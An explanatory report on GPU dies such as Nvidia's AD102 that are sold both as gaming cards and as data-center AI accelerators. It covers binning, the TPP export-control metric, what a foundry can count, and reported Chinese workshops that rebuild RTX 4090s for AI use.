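# GPU dies sold both as gaming cards and as data-center AI accelerators

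## How one die becomes several products, and what a foundry can count

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. GPUs were first used to draw images in video games, but the same arithmetic suits neural networks, and GPUs now do much of the work of training and running AI models. Each GPU is built around a die, a rectangular piece of silicon that carries a complete circuit. A foundry is a company that makes dies to other companies' designs, producing many at a time on round silicon wafers. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose customers include the GPU designers Nvidia and AMD.

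Some die designs go into several kinds of product. Nvidia, for example, uses its AD102 die in the RTX 4090, a gaming card, and the L40, a data-center accelerator. A shared die is a design used in both gaming products and data-center AI products.

Shared dies make it harder to measure how much AI computing power exists. The foundry is an attractive counting point (a stage of production or sale at which an inspector or regulator could count chips) because very few companies can make advanced dies. But AD102 dies for gaming PCs and for servers come off the same wafers, so how useful the foundry's count is depends on what happens to the dies afterwards and who decides that.

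### From design to finished card

Nvidia owns no chip factories. The *Business* chapter of its fiscal 2026 annual report lists outside suppliers for every stage of production: TSMC and Samsung for wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung for memory; and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet for final assembly and testing.

Nvidia's own engineers design the die, choosing how many streaming multiprocessors (SMs) and how much cache it will have. SMs are the compute blocks that repeat across an Nvidia GPU, and cache is the fast memory on the die itself. The engineers also choose which kind of outside memory the die can use, because each kind needs its own circuits, which take up room on the die. Annotated photographs of GB202, the die in the RTX 5090 gaming card, show eight controllers for GDDR7 memory, with their connections along three edges (TechPowerUp, 2025).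 No later step can make that die work with a different kind of memory.

The design then becomes a mask set. A mask works like a stencil for printing one layer of the circuit onto the wafer. Leading-edge chips need more than 60 such layers, each with its own mask, and every chip design needs its own set, according to *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, a 2022 article by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. Foundries can supply the masks as well as the wafers. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists mask technology among its services. Once the masks exist, the die's area, its transistor count and the number of SMs physically on it are fixed. Any correction requires at least some new masks, new wafers and a few months.

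The foundry prints many copies of the design on each wafer. Some copies have flaws, and a flaw may ruin a single SM while the rest of the die still works. In an electrical test, usually done while the wafer is still whole, a machine lowers fine probes onto each die and records which blocks work, how fast they run and how much power they draw. Foundries, packaging companies and specialist test houses all sell this service. TSMC offers testing together with packaging, but Nvidia does not name the company that probes its wafers. A foundry therefore may or may not have the test results for a given die.

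The maker then bins the dies, sorting them by defects, speed and power and assigning each to a product. SemiAccurate, a chip-industry news site, gives the example of a bin for chips that reach 2.8 GHz on less than 75 watts. If a chip misses a target, the maker can switch off the weak part and sell the rest, as AMD did with a line of three-core processors. This works well for GPUs because they consist largely of copies of the same block, and small blocks help too. SemiAccurate reported that an older Nvidia die, GK104, apparently let Nvidia switch off smaller pieces than its predecessors had, in exchange for some extra area. SemiAnalysis judged in *Nvidia Ada Lovelace Leaked Specifications, Die Sizes, Architecture, Cost, And Performance Analysis* that by 2022 binning had made nearly every GPU die saleable in some form.

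Nvidia's AD103 die, for example, measures 378.6 square millimeters and has 80 streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Ada Lovelace and GeForce RTX 40-Series* lists three desktop gaming cards built on it: the RTX 4080 Super with all 80 SMs enabled, the RTX 4080 with 76 and the RTX 4070 Ti Super with 66. The RTX 4080 Super came out 14 months after the RTX 4080 and cost $200 less, so the product range depends on the market as well as on the quality of the dies. A disabled SM is not necessarily defective, because the designer can switch off working SMs if demand for a cheaper card exceeds the supply of flawed dies.

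The manufacturer normally disables blocks permanently by burning tiny fuses on the die. In February 2025, some RTX 5090 cards reached shops with eight render output units missing, the blocks that write finished pixels. One owner reinstalled his drivers and switched between the card's two firmware versions, but neither restored the units. TechPowerUp (2025) then found the same loss in its own sample of that model. Nvidia said the fault affected 0.5% of RTX 5090 and RTX 5070 Ti chips (Morales, *Nvidia explains the missing ROPs*). The case fits the usual account that the limit is in the silicon and software cannot remove it, though one faulty batch does not prove that every disabled block on every GPU is beyond recovery.

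### Packaging, memory and the board

A packaging company cuts the wafer apart and mounts each good die on a small carrier with electrical contacts underneath. Depending on the memory the chip uses, this step determines almost everything about the product or very little.

GDDR memory comes as separate chips placed around the GPU and connected to it through the circuit board. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes as stacks of memory dies beside the GPU die in the same package, joined to it by thousands of very short connections. HBM is faster and more expensive. The fastest card in the Tom's Hardware list, the RTX 4090, moves 1,008 gigabytes a second to and from its GDDR6X chips. A US tariff note of January 2026, which the customs broker GOMSA (2026) reproduces, covers AI chips in two bands of memory bandwidth, the lower of which starts at 4,500 gigabytes a second. The gap matters because a large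 language model has to fetch its stored weights from memory repeatedly as it generates text, and slow memory leaves the compute blocks idle.

Joining HBM to a GPU takes advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. The packaged chip already contains its memory, so it can hardly become anything except an accelerator. Most gaming GPUs don't use advanced packaging, so an inspector who counted only CoWoS packages would miss them. The foundry also doesn't always do the packaging itself. For production in the United States, TSMC makes the chips in Arizona, and Amkor and SPIL do the advanced packaging, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026).

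A gaming GPU gets its memory later, from a board partner, a company that buys GPUs from Nvidia or AMD and builds them into graphics cards. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia sells the die at a markup and negotiates the price of the memory, and the partner buys that memory and fits it along with the power components and cooling. The same die can therefore be sold with different amounts of memory. Nvidia's RTX 4060 Ti, for example, came with 8 gigabytes for $399 or 16 gigabytes for $499, and both versions had the same die, 34 SMs and the same memory bandwidth. The extra memory makes a modest difference to a gamer, but it lets someone running AI models use one about twice as large. Board assembly is also easier to undo than the earlier steps, since a workshop with the right tools can unsolder a GPU and put it on another board.

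Firmware on the finished card sets its clock speeds and power limit. The driver, the software that connects the card to the rest of the computer, identifies the card as a particular product and enables the matching functions. Nvidia describes a strategy of serving several multi-billion-dollar markets with the same underlying technology and a different software stack for each. Unlike fuses, firmware and drivers can change after the sale.

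Once a card is sold, even the chip's designer has only a partial view of where it ends up. Nvidia's direct customers are mostly other businesses, including board makers, distributors and manufacturers that build servers for other brands. In *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

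### Why designers share a die

A designer could make a separate die for each market, as Nvidia does for its most expensive accelerators. The usual explanation for sharing one die is the cost of the mask set, which is spread over all the dies sold from that set. SemiAnalysis put the cost of a set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for the 90 to 45 nanometer generations of manufacturing, above $1 million at 28 nanometers, above $10 million at 7 and heading for $40 million at 3.

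This explanation is weaker for Nvidia than it looks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* reports a panelist's remark that mask cost matters less for leading-edge, high-performance chips than for products with thin margins. Nvidia's graphics segment, which covers gaming and workstation GPUs, had revenue of $22.5 billion in fiscal 2026, and a $40 million mask set is less than 0.2% of that. But a new die also needs engineers to design it and check that it works. SemiAnalysis says this checking is the largest single cost for newcomers to chip design, and puts a startup's total bill for a 7-nanometer chip at $50 million to $75 million. Even a rich company has a limited number of good chip engineers, and each extra die takes up some of them.

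The other reasons probably matter more. A wide range of products lets the designer use more of the flawed dies, since one that falls short of the specification for a server card may still work well in a gaming card. A shared die also lets the designer respond to changes in demand after the wafers are in production. Tom's Hardware used this to explain why Nvidia never released a gaming card above the RTX 4090. It said AI customers wanted AD102 dies, and Nvidia preferred to sell them data-center products at higher prices. This is the publication's interpretation, not a statement from Nvidia, though the incentive is clear.

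Nvidia is open about using one die in several products. The company's technical papers on its current gaming cards and on the related workstation cards both include a diagram of the same complete chip, GB202.

### Measuring the products: total processing performance

To compare products from one die, or from different dies, one needs a measure. The US government's is total processing performance (TPP), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security defines in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

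TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because datasheets count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the datasheet figure. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. In the bureau's example, a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800 at either bit length.

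Manufacturers often advertise rates with "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros in the data and doubles the advertised figure. TPP counts only the dense rate, which is measured without sparsity. The RTX 4080 Super has an advertised peak of 836 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity, so its dense rate is 418 trillion and its TPP is 418 × 8, or 3,344. The same calculation gives the following results for the other desktop cards on AD103 and for those on the smaller AD104, with all rates from Tom's Hardware.

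| Card | Die | SMs on, of total | Dense 8-bit rate (trillion/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4080 Super | AD103 | 80 of 80 | 418 | 3,344 |
| RTX 4080 | AD103 | 76 of 80 | 390 | 3,120 |
| RTX 4070 Ti Super | AD103 | 66 of 80 | 353 | 2,824 |
| RTX 4070 Ti | AD104 | 60 of 60 | 320.5 | 2,564 |
| RTX 4070 Super | AD104 | 56 of 60 | 284 | 2,272 |
| RTX 4070 | AD104 | 46 of 60 | 233 | 1,864 |

TPP is therefore a property of the finished product. A foundry that knew the clock speed could calculate a die's maximum TPP, but binning and firmware determine the actual figure. The same is true of performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters. Disabled SMs still take up area, so the RTX 4080 Super has a density of about 8.8, while the RTX 4070 Ti Super, which uses the same die, has a density of about 7.5.

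TPP also leaves out memory. The two versions of the RTX 4060 Ti have the same TPP, although one can hold a much larger model. The tariff note in GOMSA's copy uses the same TPP formula but also sets limits on memory bandwidth, which partly makes up for the omission.

### What the foundry knows

The table below sorts facts about a GDDR chip, such as AD103, by who decides them and whether the foundry would ordinarily know them.

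| Fact | Who settles it | Does the foundry know? |
|---|---|---|
| Which design it is, and whose | Designer, before the masks | Yes |
| Die area and transistor count | Designer, before the masks | Yes |
| Number of wafers made and shipped | Designer's orders, foundry's output | Yes |
| Which dies work, and how well | Manufacturing flaws; the test reveals them | Only if it runs the test or receives the results |
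| SMs and cache switched on | Designer, at binning | Not normally |
| Amount of memory | Designer and board partner | No |
| Board, firmware and product name | Designer and board partner | No |
| Buyer and country | Distributors, server makers, resellers | No |
| Whether it runs games or AI | The user, who can change it any day | No |

TSMC's own statements are consistent with the lower half of the table. In its annual report for 2024, the company warned that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products and for what (quoted in Taipei Times, 2025). The warning came months after the discovery that AI chips from TSMC had reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, through intermediaries, so TSMC had an obvious interest in stressing how little it can see. Still, the claim fits TSMC's business. It has never sold a chip under its own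 name, and in 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. Its work ends with the wafer unless a customer also orders packaging or testing.

TSMC reports 58% of its 2025 revenue under "high performance computing", a category that includes AI accelerators, gaming GPUs, PC processors and game console chips. An inspector with access to its order books could get a count for each design, and could ask the customer what each batch was for. But the customer may not have decided when production starts, and being able to decide late is much of the reason for sharing a die between products.

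Die counts are much easier to interpret when the die has no gaming version. GH100, the die in Nvidia's H100 accelerator, uses HBM and has no gaming product. Working GH100 dies go through advanced packaging and into data-center accelerators, so the number of dies, minus those that fail, approximates the number of accelerators, though it doesn't show who bought them. An inspector would have to tell the two kinds of die apart by their design, because both can be made on the same process. AD102 and GH100 are both made on the TSMC process that Nvidia calls 4N, and they are closer in size and transistor count than their predecessors were, according to Tom's Hardware.

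Suppose, then, that a foundry reports N dies of a shared design. What can anyone conclude about AI capacity? It helps to split the answer into factors:

AI capacity = N × (share of dies that end up in a product) × (share of those that run AI) × (average performance of the ones that do)

The foundry supplies the die count, N. The share of dies that end up in a product is probably high, because designers readily sell flawed GPUs. Average performance is uncertain, but within limits. The weakest AD103 card in the table has 16% less TPP than the strongest, and the weakest AD104 card has 27% less. The share that runs AI could be anything from none to all, and nothing on the wafer narrows that range. N alone therefore gives only an upper limit on the AI capacity from a shared die.

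## AD102, the die in the RTX 4090 and the L40

AD102 is the largest die in Ada Lovelace, the generation of GPUs that Nvidia launched in 2022. It has an area of 608.5 square millimeters, usually rounded to 609, and 76.3 billion transistors, according to Nvidia's white paper on that generation. A complete AD102 has 144 SMs in 12 clusters of 12. Each SM contains four tensor cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers and do most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The die also holds 96 megabytes of cache and 12 memory controllers, each 32 bits wide.

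Nvidia's main AD102 products are the RTX 4090 for gamers, the RTX 6000 Ada for workstations, and the L40 and L40S for servers. In the table below, computing rates are in trillions of dense operations a second. FP8 and FP16 are 8-bit and 16-bit number formats. The two FP16 rows differ in how precisely the card adds up its results.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 6000 Ada | L40 | L40S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 2022 | Late 2022 | September 2022 (announced) | August 2023 |
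| Price | $1,599 | Over $7,000 | No list price | No list price |
| SMs on, of 144 | 128 | 142 | 142 | 142 |
| Cache on, of 96 MB | 72 MB | 96 MB | 96 MB | 96 MB |
| Memory | 24 GB GDDR6X | 48 GB GDDR6 | 48 GB GDDR6 | 48 GB GDDR6 |
| Bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,008 | 960 | 864 | 864 |
| Power limit | 450 W | 300 W | 300 W | 350 W |
| Cooling | Fans on card | Fan on card | Server's fans | Server's fans |
| FP8 rate | 660.6 | 728.5 | 362 | 733 |
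| FP16 rate, 16-bit sums | 330.3 | 364.2 | 181 | 366.5 |
| FP16 rate, 32-bit sums | 165.2 | 364.2 | 181 | 366.5 |
| TPP | 5,285 | 5,828 | 2,896 | 5,864 |

The RTX 6000 Ada figures come from Nvidia's companion paper on its workstation cards, except the price, which comes from TechSpot, a technology news site. For the L40, Nvidia (2023) gives a single FP16 rate without specifying the precision of the sums, but lists the same rate for BF16, another 16-bit format. Nvidia's datasheet for the L40S lists FP16 rates of 362.05 dense and 733 with sparsity, although sparsity should exactly double the rate. The table uses 366.5, which is half of 733 and is the dense rate listed by the hardware site ServeTheHome.

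### SMs, cache and memory

Nvidia switches off 16 SMs and a quarter of the cache on the RTX 4090, but only two SMs and none of the cache on the other three cards. A die with enough good SMs and cache for an L40 therefore also has enough for an RTX 4090, but a die with a flaw in its cache can become an RTX 4090 and not an L40. Test results for a wafer could show the maximum number of L40-class cards it yields, but not how many Nvidia chose to make.

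The cards differ in memory because their boards carry different numbers of memory chips. GDDR6 chips hold at most 2 gigabytes each, according to a Tom's Hardware article on an unreleased AD102 prototype, so 12 chips, one for each memory controller, provide 24 gigabytes. The 48-gigabyte cards have 12 more chips on the back of the board. Workshops in China have since used the same arrangement to double the memory of RTX 4090s.

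Bandwidth depends on how fast the memory chips run:

Bandwidth = 384 bits × data rate per connection ÷ 8

The RTX 4090's GDDR6X runs at 21 gigabits a second per pin, for a total bandwidth of 1,008 gigabytes a second. The RTX 6000 Ada's GDDR6 runs at 20 gigabits and the L40's at 18. The gaming card has the fastest memory of the four cards, but half as much of it as the others.

Nvidia lists memory error correction, which detects and repairs flipped bits, as a feature of the L40 and L40S. This matters to a company running thousands of cards for months. GDDR6 cards have no extra chips for the check data, so the memory controller stores it among the ordinary data. Every AD102 presumably has the circuits for this, and firmware or the driver turns them on.

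The L40 also supports Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which divides one card among several virtual machines. Nvidia doesn't offer this software for its gaming cards. The difference is due more to software and licensing than to the die. Nvidia has pointed out that desktops and laptops use the same driver that runs AI workloads in the cloud.

Cooling and power are also settled late. The L40 and L40S have fanless heat sinks that rely on a server's airflow, so they would overheat in an ordinary gaming PC. The rates in the table are less comparable than they look because Nvidia calculates peak rates at the boost clock, the highest speed it advertises, and the power limit in the firmware may keep a 300-watt card from holding that speed under a heavy load.

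These four cards are only part of the AD102 range. Nvidia's driver recognizes a card by its identification number, and the AD102 products are in one block of Nvidia's list of these numbers, a copy of which Debian distributes with its version of the driver. The block also includes two smaller workstation cards, two products for the Chinese market (the RTX 4090 D and the L20), and one version of the RTX 4070 Ti Super, a gaming card normally built on the smaller AD103. The list doesn't name the dies, but Nvidia probably used badly flawed AD102 dies in this version, since the card needs only 66 SMs. If so, an inspector who counted finished RTX 4070 Ti Supers still couldn't determine how many of each die went into them.

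### Why the tensor rates differ

A tensor core multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running sum. If it keeps the sum in FP16, small products can be lost to rounding. For example, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because FP16 cannot represent 2,049. Developers therefore usually keep the sums in 32 bits when they train a model.

Using 32-bit sums halves the RTX 4090's FP16 rate, from 330.3 trillion operations a second to 165.2 trillion. The RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, runs at 364.2 trillion either way, so with 32-bit sums it is 2.2 times as fast as the RTX 4090, although it has only 11% more SMs. Nvidia's papers show the same pattern in the previous generation, in which both cards used the GA102 die. The gaming RTX 3090 Ti dropped from 160 trillion to 80 trillion, while the RTX A6000 stayed at 154.8 trillion. The tensor cores on the die can evidently run at the full rate,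 and Nvidia limits them on gaming cards.

The limit doesn't affect FP8, for which the RTX 4090 reaches 660.6 trillion operations per second with either kind of sum. It also doesn't affect TPP, which uses a chip's best result, so two cards with similar TPP can differ in speed by a factor of two at a common kind of training arithmetic.

The L40 has a broader limit. The peak rate of a card's tensor cores is:

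Rate = number of tensor cores × operations per clock cycle × clock speed

The RTX 4090's 512 tensor cores each do 512 FP8 operations per cycle at 2.52 GHz, for a total of 660.6 trillion operations per second. The L40 has 568 tensor cores, and its ordinary 32-bit rate implies a clock of about 2.49 GHz. Nvidia lists its FP8 rate as 362 trillion operations per second, half the 724 trillion it would reach at 512 operations per core per cycle. The L40's 8-bit integer rate is also halved, while the RTX 4090 processes 8-bit integers at full speed, so the L40's lower rate isn't simply the gaming card's limit on 32-bit floating-point sums.

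The L40S doesn't have this limit. It has the same number of SMs and the same memory as the L40, and its ordinary 32-bit rate is only 1% higher, but its tensor rates are twice as high. Nvidia hasn't explained why. The L40S's extra 50 watts may be part of the reason, but they can't be all of it, because the RTX 6000 Ada has full tensor rates at 300 watts, the same power as the L40.

Product positioning seems a better explanation. At launch, the L40 was mainly a graphics product. The Next Platform (2022), a site that covers data-center hardware, described it as a card for visualization, rendering and inference (running a trained model). It also reported that Nvidia was putting eight L40s in each of its servers for 3D simulation. The L40S datasheet (Nvidia, 2023) is dated August 2023, when AI developers were struggling to get enough H100s. Its charts cover fine-tuning and image generation.

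Nvidia doesn't document whether it sets these tensor limits with fuses or with firmware. Either way, an L40S has twice the TPP of an L40 with the same die. The L40's TPP is even lower than the RTX 4080 Super's 3,344, though the 4080 Super's die is 38% smaller. The spread among AD103 gaming cards was only 16%, so the die is a much poorer guide to performance for AD102 than for AD103.

A performance figure for the die can easily mislead readers about a particular card that uses it. In its launch article, The Next Platform relied on a keynote chart, before Nvidia had published the white paper, and put the new chip's FP8 rate with sparsity at 1,400 trillion operations per second. That was about right for the RTX 6000 Ada, but the L40's official figure turned out to be 724 trillion.

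None of these differences is visible on an unsorted wafer. Every AD102 on it has the same 144 SMs, cache and tensor cores, and none has memory chips, a cooler or firmware yet. The dies differ in their flaws, but a flaw only rules out some products.

### The gap between AD102 cards and the H100

AD102 has nearly as many transistors as GH100, the 80-billion-transistor die in the H100. Their tensor cores are also of the same generation, according to The Next Platform. The bigger differences are in how quickly data reaches those cores, and they are built into the design. AD102's memory controllers support GDDR but not HBM, and no AD102 card has NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between GPUs.

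Supermicro, a server maker, publishes specifications for the L40S beside those of the H100 NVL, a product consisting of two H100s. Halving the H100 NVL's figures, and taking out sparsity, gives the comparison for one GPU:

| | L40S | One GPU of an H100 NVL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 rate (trillion/s) | 733 | 1,979 | 2.7 |
| Memory | 48 GB | 94 GB | 2.0 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 864 | 3,900 | 4.5 |

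The speed difference a user notices depends on the workload. Suppose one person is using a language model whose weights take up 40 gigabytes. The GPU has to read all the weights for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates, so the L40S, which can read 864 gigabytes a second, can produce at most 864 ÷ 40, or about 22 tokens a second. The H100 can produce nearly 100. If the operator processes many users' requests together, each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. Arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck, and the H100's advantage shrinks toward a factor of 2.7.

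Training a large model is harder on the L40S, because many GPUs have to share the work and keep exchanging results. The L40S communicates through the server's PCIe slots at 64 gigabytes a second, counting both directions, while NVLink on the main server version of the H100 carries 900. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, produces 14 gigabytes of gradients (the corrections to its weights) at each training step. Sending them in one direction takes about 0.44 seconds over PCIe and 0.03 seconds over NVLink. Engineers can hide some of this delay by having the GPUs calculate and communicate at the same time, but this gets harder as they add GPUs.

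AD102 cards are therefore best at running models that fit on one card or a few, generating images, and fine-tuning. In its white paper, Nvidia recommends the L40 for "single GPU AI training and inferencing". Nvidia (2023) also compared the L40S with the A100, the HBM accelerator that preceded the H100. It reported that eight L40S cards, split evenly between two servers, fine-tuned a GPT model 1.7 times as fast as eight A100s in one server, and that the L40S generated images 1.2 times as fast as the A100.

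Those figures come from a seller and cover tasks that suit the card. The fine-tuning method was LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged, so the GPUs exchange much less data. The A100 also has no FP8 mode. Still, the L40S beats the A100 in dense FP16 arithmetic, at 366.5 trillion operations a second against 312 trillion, though it has less than half the memory bandwidth.

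With 37% of the H100's FP8 rate, the L40S is too capable for anyone counting AI chips to ignore.

### Data-center cards that run games

Some AD102 dies in servers, including those in the L40G, run games rather than AI workloads. Nvidia's cloud gaming service, GeForce Now, runs games on servers and streams the picture to players. In January 2023, Nvidia (2023) announced that Ada GPUs were going into the service, which then had more than 25 million members and 30 data centers. TechSpot tested the new top tier, which Nvidia marketed as an "RTX 4080" rig, and identified the card behind it as the L40G.

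The L40G has an AD102 die with 142 SMs, 14 more than the RTX 4090, and 24 gigabytes of GDDR6. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA L40G* also lists 48 megabytes of cache, half as much as the complete die. If that is correct, Nvidia may have used dies with good SMs but flawed cache in the L40G. The previous version of the service also used a server card built on a gaming card's die, the one in the RTX 3080.

An unofficial tracker, *GeForce NOW Specifications (Current)* (2025), lists the L40G, L40S and L40 as interchangeable in several GeForce NOW tiers in October 2025. Nvidia divides the cards into slices with 6 or 12 gigabytes of memory for the free and mid-priced tiers. So some of Nvidia's most AI-capable AD102 cards also appear to have been running games. A sales record that listed an L40S as a data-center card would have been accurate, but nobody could have told from it that the card was used for gaming.

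Nvidia hasn't disclosed how many cards the service uses. Membership is a poor guide to the number, because members play at different times and several can share a card. An L40G could also run a modest AI model when few people are playing, since it has the same 568 tensor cores as an L40. In 2025 Nvidia began upgrading the service's top tier. heise online's *GeForce Now gets RTX-5080 equivalent and new AMD Ryzen Threadripper* called another server card, the RTX PRO 6000, the obvious replacement. Nvidia could keep using the old L40Gs for gaming or move them to AI.

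### How Nvidia divided the dies

Nvidia doesn't publish how many AD102 dies went into each product, and its revenue figures combine many dies. The other evidence is indirect, and most of it is about a card that was never released.

No gaming card used more than 128 of AD102's SMs. Rumors described an RTX 4090 Ti with 142, the same number as the RTX 6000 Ada, but a leaker later reported that Nvidia had dropped it. Tom's Hardware attributed the lack of a card above the RTX 4090 to AI demand for AD102. Notebookcheck thought the likely reason was that AMD had nothing to compete with the RTX 4090. PC Gamer's *The ludicrously large RTX 4090 Ti is reportedly no longer happening* noted that Nvidia had never announced the card, which made it hard to call this a cancellation.

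The two explanations are compatible, and Tom's Hardware also mentioned the lack of competition from AMD. A die with 142 good SMs could go into the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card that sold for more than $7,000, over four times the launch price of an RTX 4090. Without competition, Nvidia had little reason to put such dies in a gaming card. But this doesn't establish that AI was their main use, since designers and film studios also use the RTX 6000 Ada for graphics. The argument also covers only the better dies, and doesn't show how many others became RTX 4090s or who bought those cards.

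When Tom's Hardware compared the RTX 40 series after the January 2024 launches, the RTX 4090 was selling online for about $2,000, 25% above its launch price. The other nine cards in the comparison were at or below their launch prices, give or take a dollar. AI buyers are a plausible cause of the AD102 card's unusual scarcity, but gamers who wanted the fastest card available would have pushed up the price in the same way.

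## Gaming cards rebuilt and deployed for AI in China

Workshops in China competed with gamers for the RTX 4090. In November 2023, a user of the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba described visiting one that was dismantling the cards. Workers moved the AD102 GPU and memory chips from each card to a different board with a cooler suited to servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*. The bare boards and old coolers went to second-hand markets, where some sold for less than $50.

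Leaked photographs showed pallets of RTX 4090s from board partners such as Gainward and Palit. The cards had reportedly arrived in China before US export rules barred their sale there, so they could have been imported legally. Because the board partners had built them for gamers, anyone counting AI chips by their first sale would have left them out.

The trade soon expanded to other cards. Harper's *Desperate Chinese factories repurpose last-gen RTX 3090 GPUs into AI accelerators* reported conversions of the RTX 3090, which is slower than the RTX 4090 but has the same 24 gigabytes of memory. Workshops then began doubling the memory of the RTX 4090. After the RTX 5090 came out in 2025, TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* described a video on the Chinese site Bilibili that showed technicians moving the card's GB202 GPU to custom two-slot boards.

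### What a rebuild changes

Large gaming cards are poorly suited to servers. Some RTX 4090s are thick enough to cover four expansion slots, the evenly spaced positions where cards plug in, so a chassis with room for eight two-slot cards would hold only four of them. Gaming coolers also release most of their heat inside the case (Spider's Web, *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka*, 2026). Eight RTX 4090s at full power give off 3.6 kilowatts of heat, and in a tight row each card would draw in air already heated by its neighbors.

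Workshops therefore fit a blower, a two-slot cooler whose fan pushes air along the card and out the back of the server. Blowers have drawbacks on powerful GPUs, but Harper considers them the better choice for machines with several cards.

A workshop can add memory to the card but leaves the GPU itself unchanged. The GPU's disabled SMs stay off, so an RTX 4090 has the same TPP of 5,285 before and after the rebuild. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* reports that a Russian YouTuber took apart a 48-gigabyte version and found memory chips on both sides of a board much like the RTX 3090's, which has 24 places for them.

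The extra memory makes a gaming card a close substitute for a much more expensive product. TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs* gave a price of about $2,500 for a 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 D, Nvidia's slightly slower version of the RTX 4090 for China. The RTX 6000 Ada, which has the same die and amount of memory, cost $7,000. If the added chips run at the standard speed, the rebuilt card also reads its memory faster than an L40S, at 1,008 gigabytes a second against 864. At those rates, a language model with 40 gigabytes of weights can generate at most 25 tokens a second for one user on the rebuilt card, compared with 22 on the L40S.

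### How many cards

A factory manager told the Financial Times that his workers had taken apart more than 4,000 Nvidia gaming cards in December 2023. TrendForce's *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024) summarized the newspaper's report of January 10, 2024. The same factory had handled about 1,000 cards in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. The newspaper's sources, two factory managers and two chip buyers, put the whole trade at thousands of cards a month, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*.

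This account is first-hand, but it covers one factory in one month, and a manager has no reason to understate his own business. December may also have been unusual, since the export rules had changed in October and workshops still had old stock to use up. If all 4,000 cards were RTX 4090s, their combined peak FP8 rate equaled that of about 1,300 H100s. The managers said their main customers were public enterprises and small AI labs that hadn't stockpiled accelerators before October, so these dies probably were used for AI.

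In a June 2025 tender from Xinjiang, in the far west of China, a company called Urumqi Jiangsuan set out plans for a computing hub. It was to have more than 8,000 H200s (H100s with more and faster memory), 12,000 RTX 4090s and 4,500 servers with Huawei chips. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* (December 2025) drew on more than 100 tenders and academic papers, including this tender. In FP8 arithmetic, the RTX 4090s would match about 4,000 H100s and supply a third of the hub's Nvidia capacity. In FP16 with 32-bit sums, which developers commonly use for training, they would match only 2,000 and supply a fifth.

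The tender shows that a buyer wanted the cards, but not that any were delivered. Filling it would have taken the factory described by the Financial Times three months at its December rate of output. Technical papers are better evidence of delivery because researchers report the machines they used, but the numbers of cards are tiny. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe*, for example, describes tests on one server with eight RTX 4090s and another with eight A800s. Nvidia made the A800 for the Chinese market, so both servers were probably in China.

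Rental and resale offers also show that cards reached data centers. Notebookcheck reported that a customer of the Chinese cloud provider AutoDL had found RTX 4090 Ds with 48 gigabytes of memory and RTX 4080 Supers with 32 gigabytes, both twice the normal amount, for rent. TweakTown reported a price of $0.03 an hour for the RTX 4080 Super. That would barely cover the cost of electricity, so it may be a promotional rate or a mistake.

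Later, some Chinese data centers were selling 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 Ds for 20,000 to 40,000 yuan (roughly $2,700 to $5,500), according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*. An AI data center reportedly has to keep more than 70% of its capacity busy to make a profit, and actual use was below 20%. The article doesn't give the number of cards, and its author didn't know whether they had ever run. Even a complete count of gaming cards in Chinese data centers could therefore greatly overstate the AI work they were doing.

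Gamers Nexus, a hardware review outlet, spent about three weeks investigating the trade in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan, and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops that salvage GPUs from dead boards and give some cards more memory than Nvidia's own versions have. One technician treated removing a GPU and preparing it for a new board as routine. The team also spoke to a buyer in the United States who strips graphics cards and ships the GPUs to Chinese companies.

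This is strong evidence that the skills are common and that cards enter the trade through several routes, but weak evidence of how many cards are involved. Gamers Nexus values the black market at billions of dollars a year, but that figure covers high-end AI GPUs in general and doesn't separate gaming cards from accelerators. The buyer who ships bare GPUs is also a problem for anyone tracking finished cards, because the board with the original serial number may never leave the United States.

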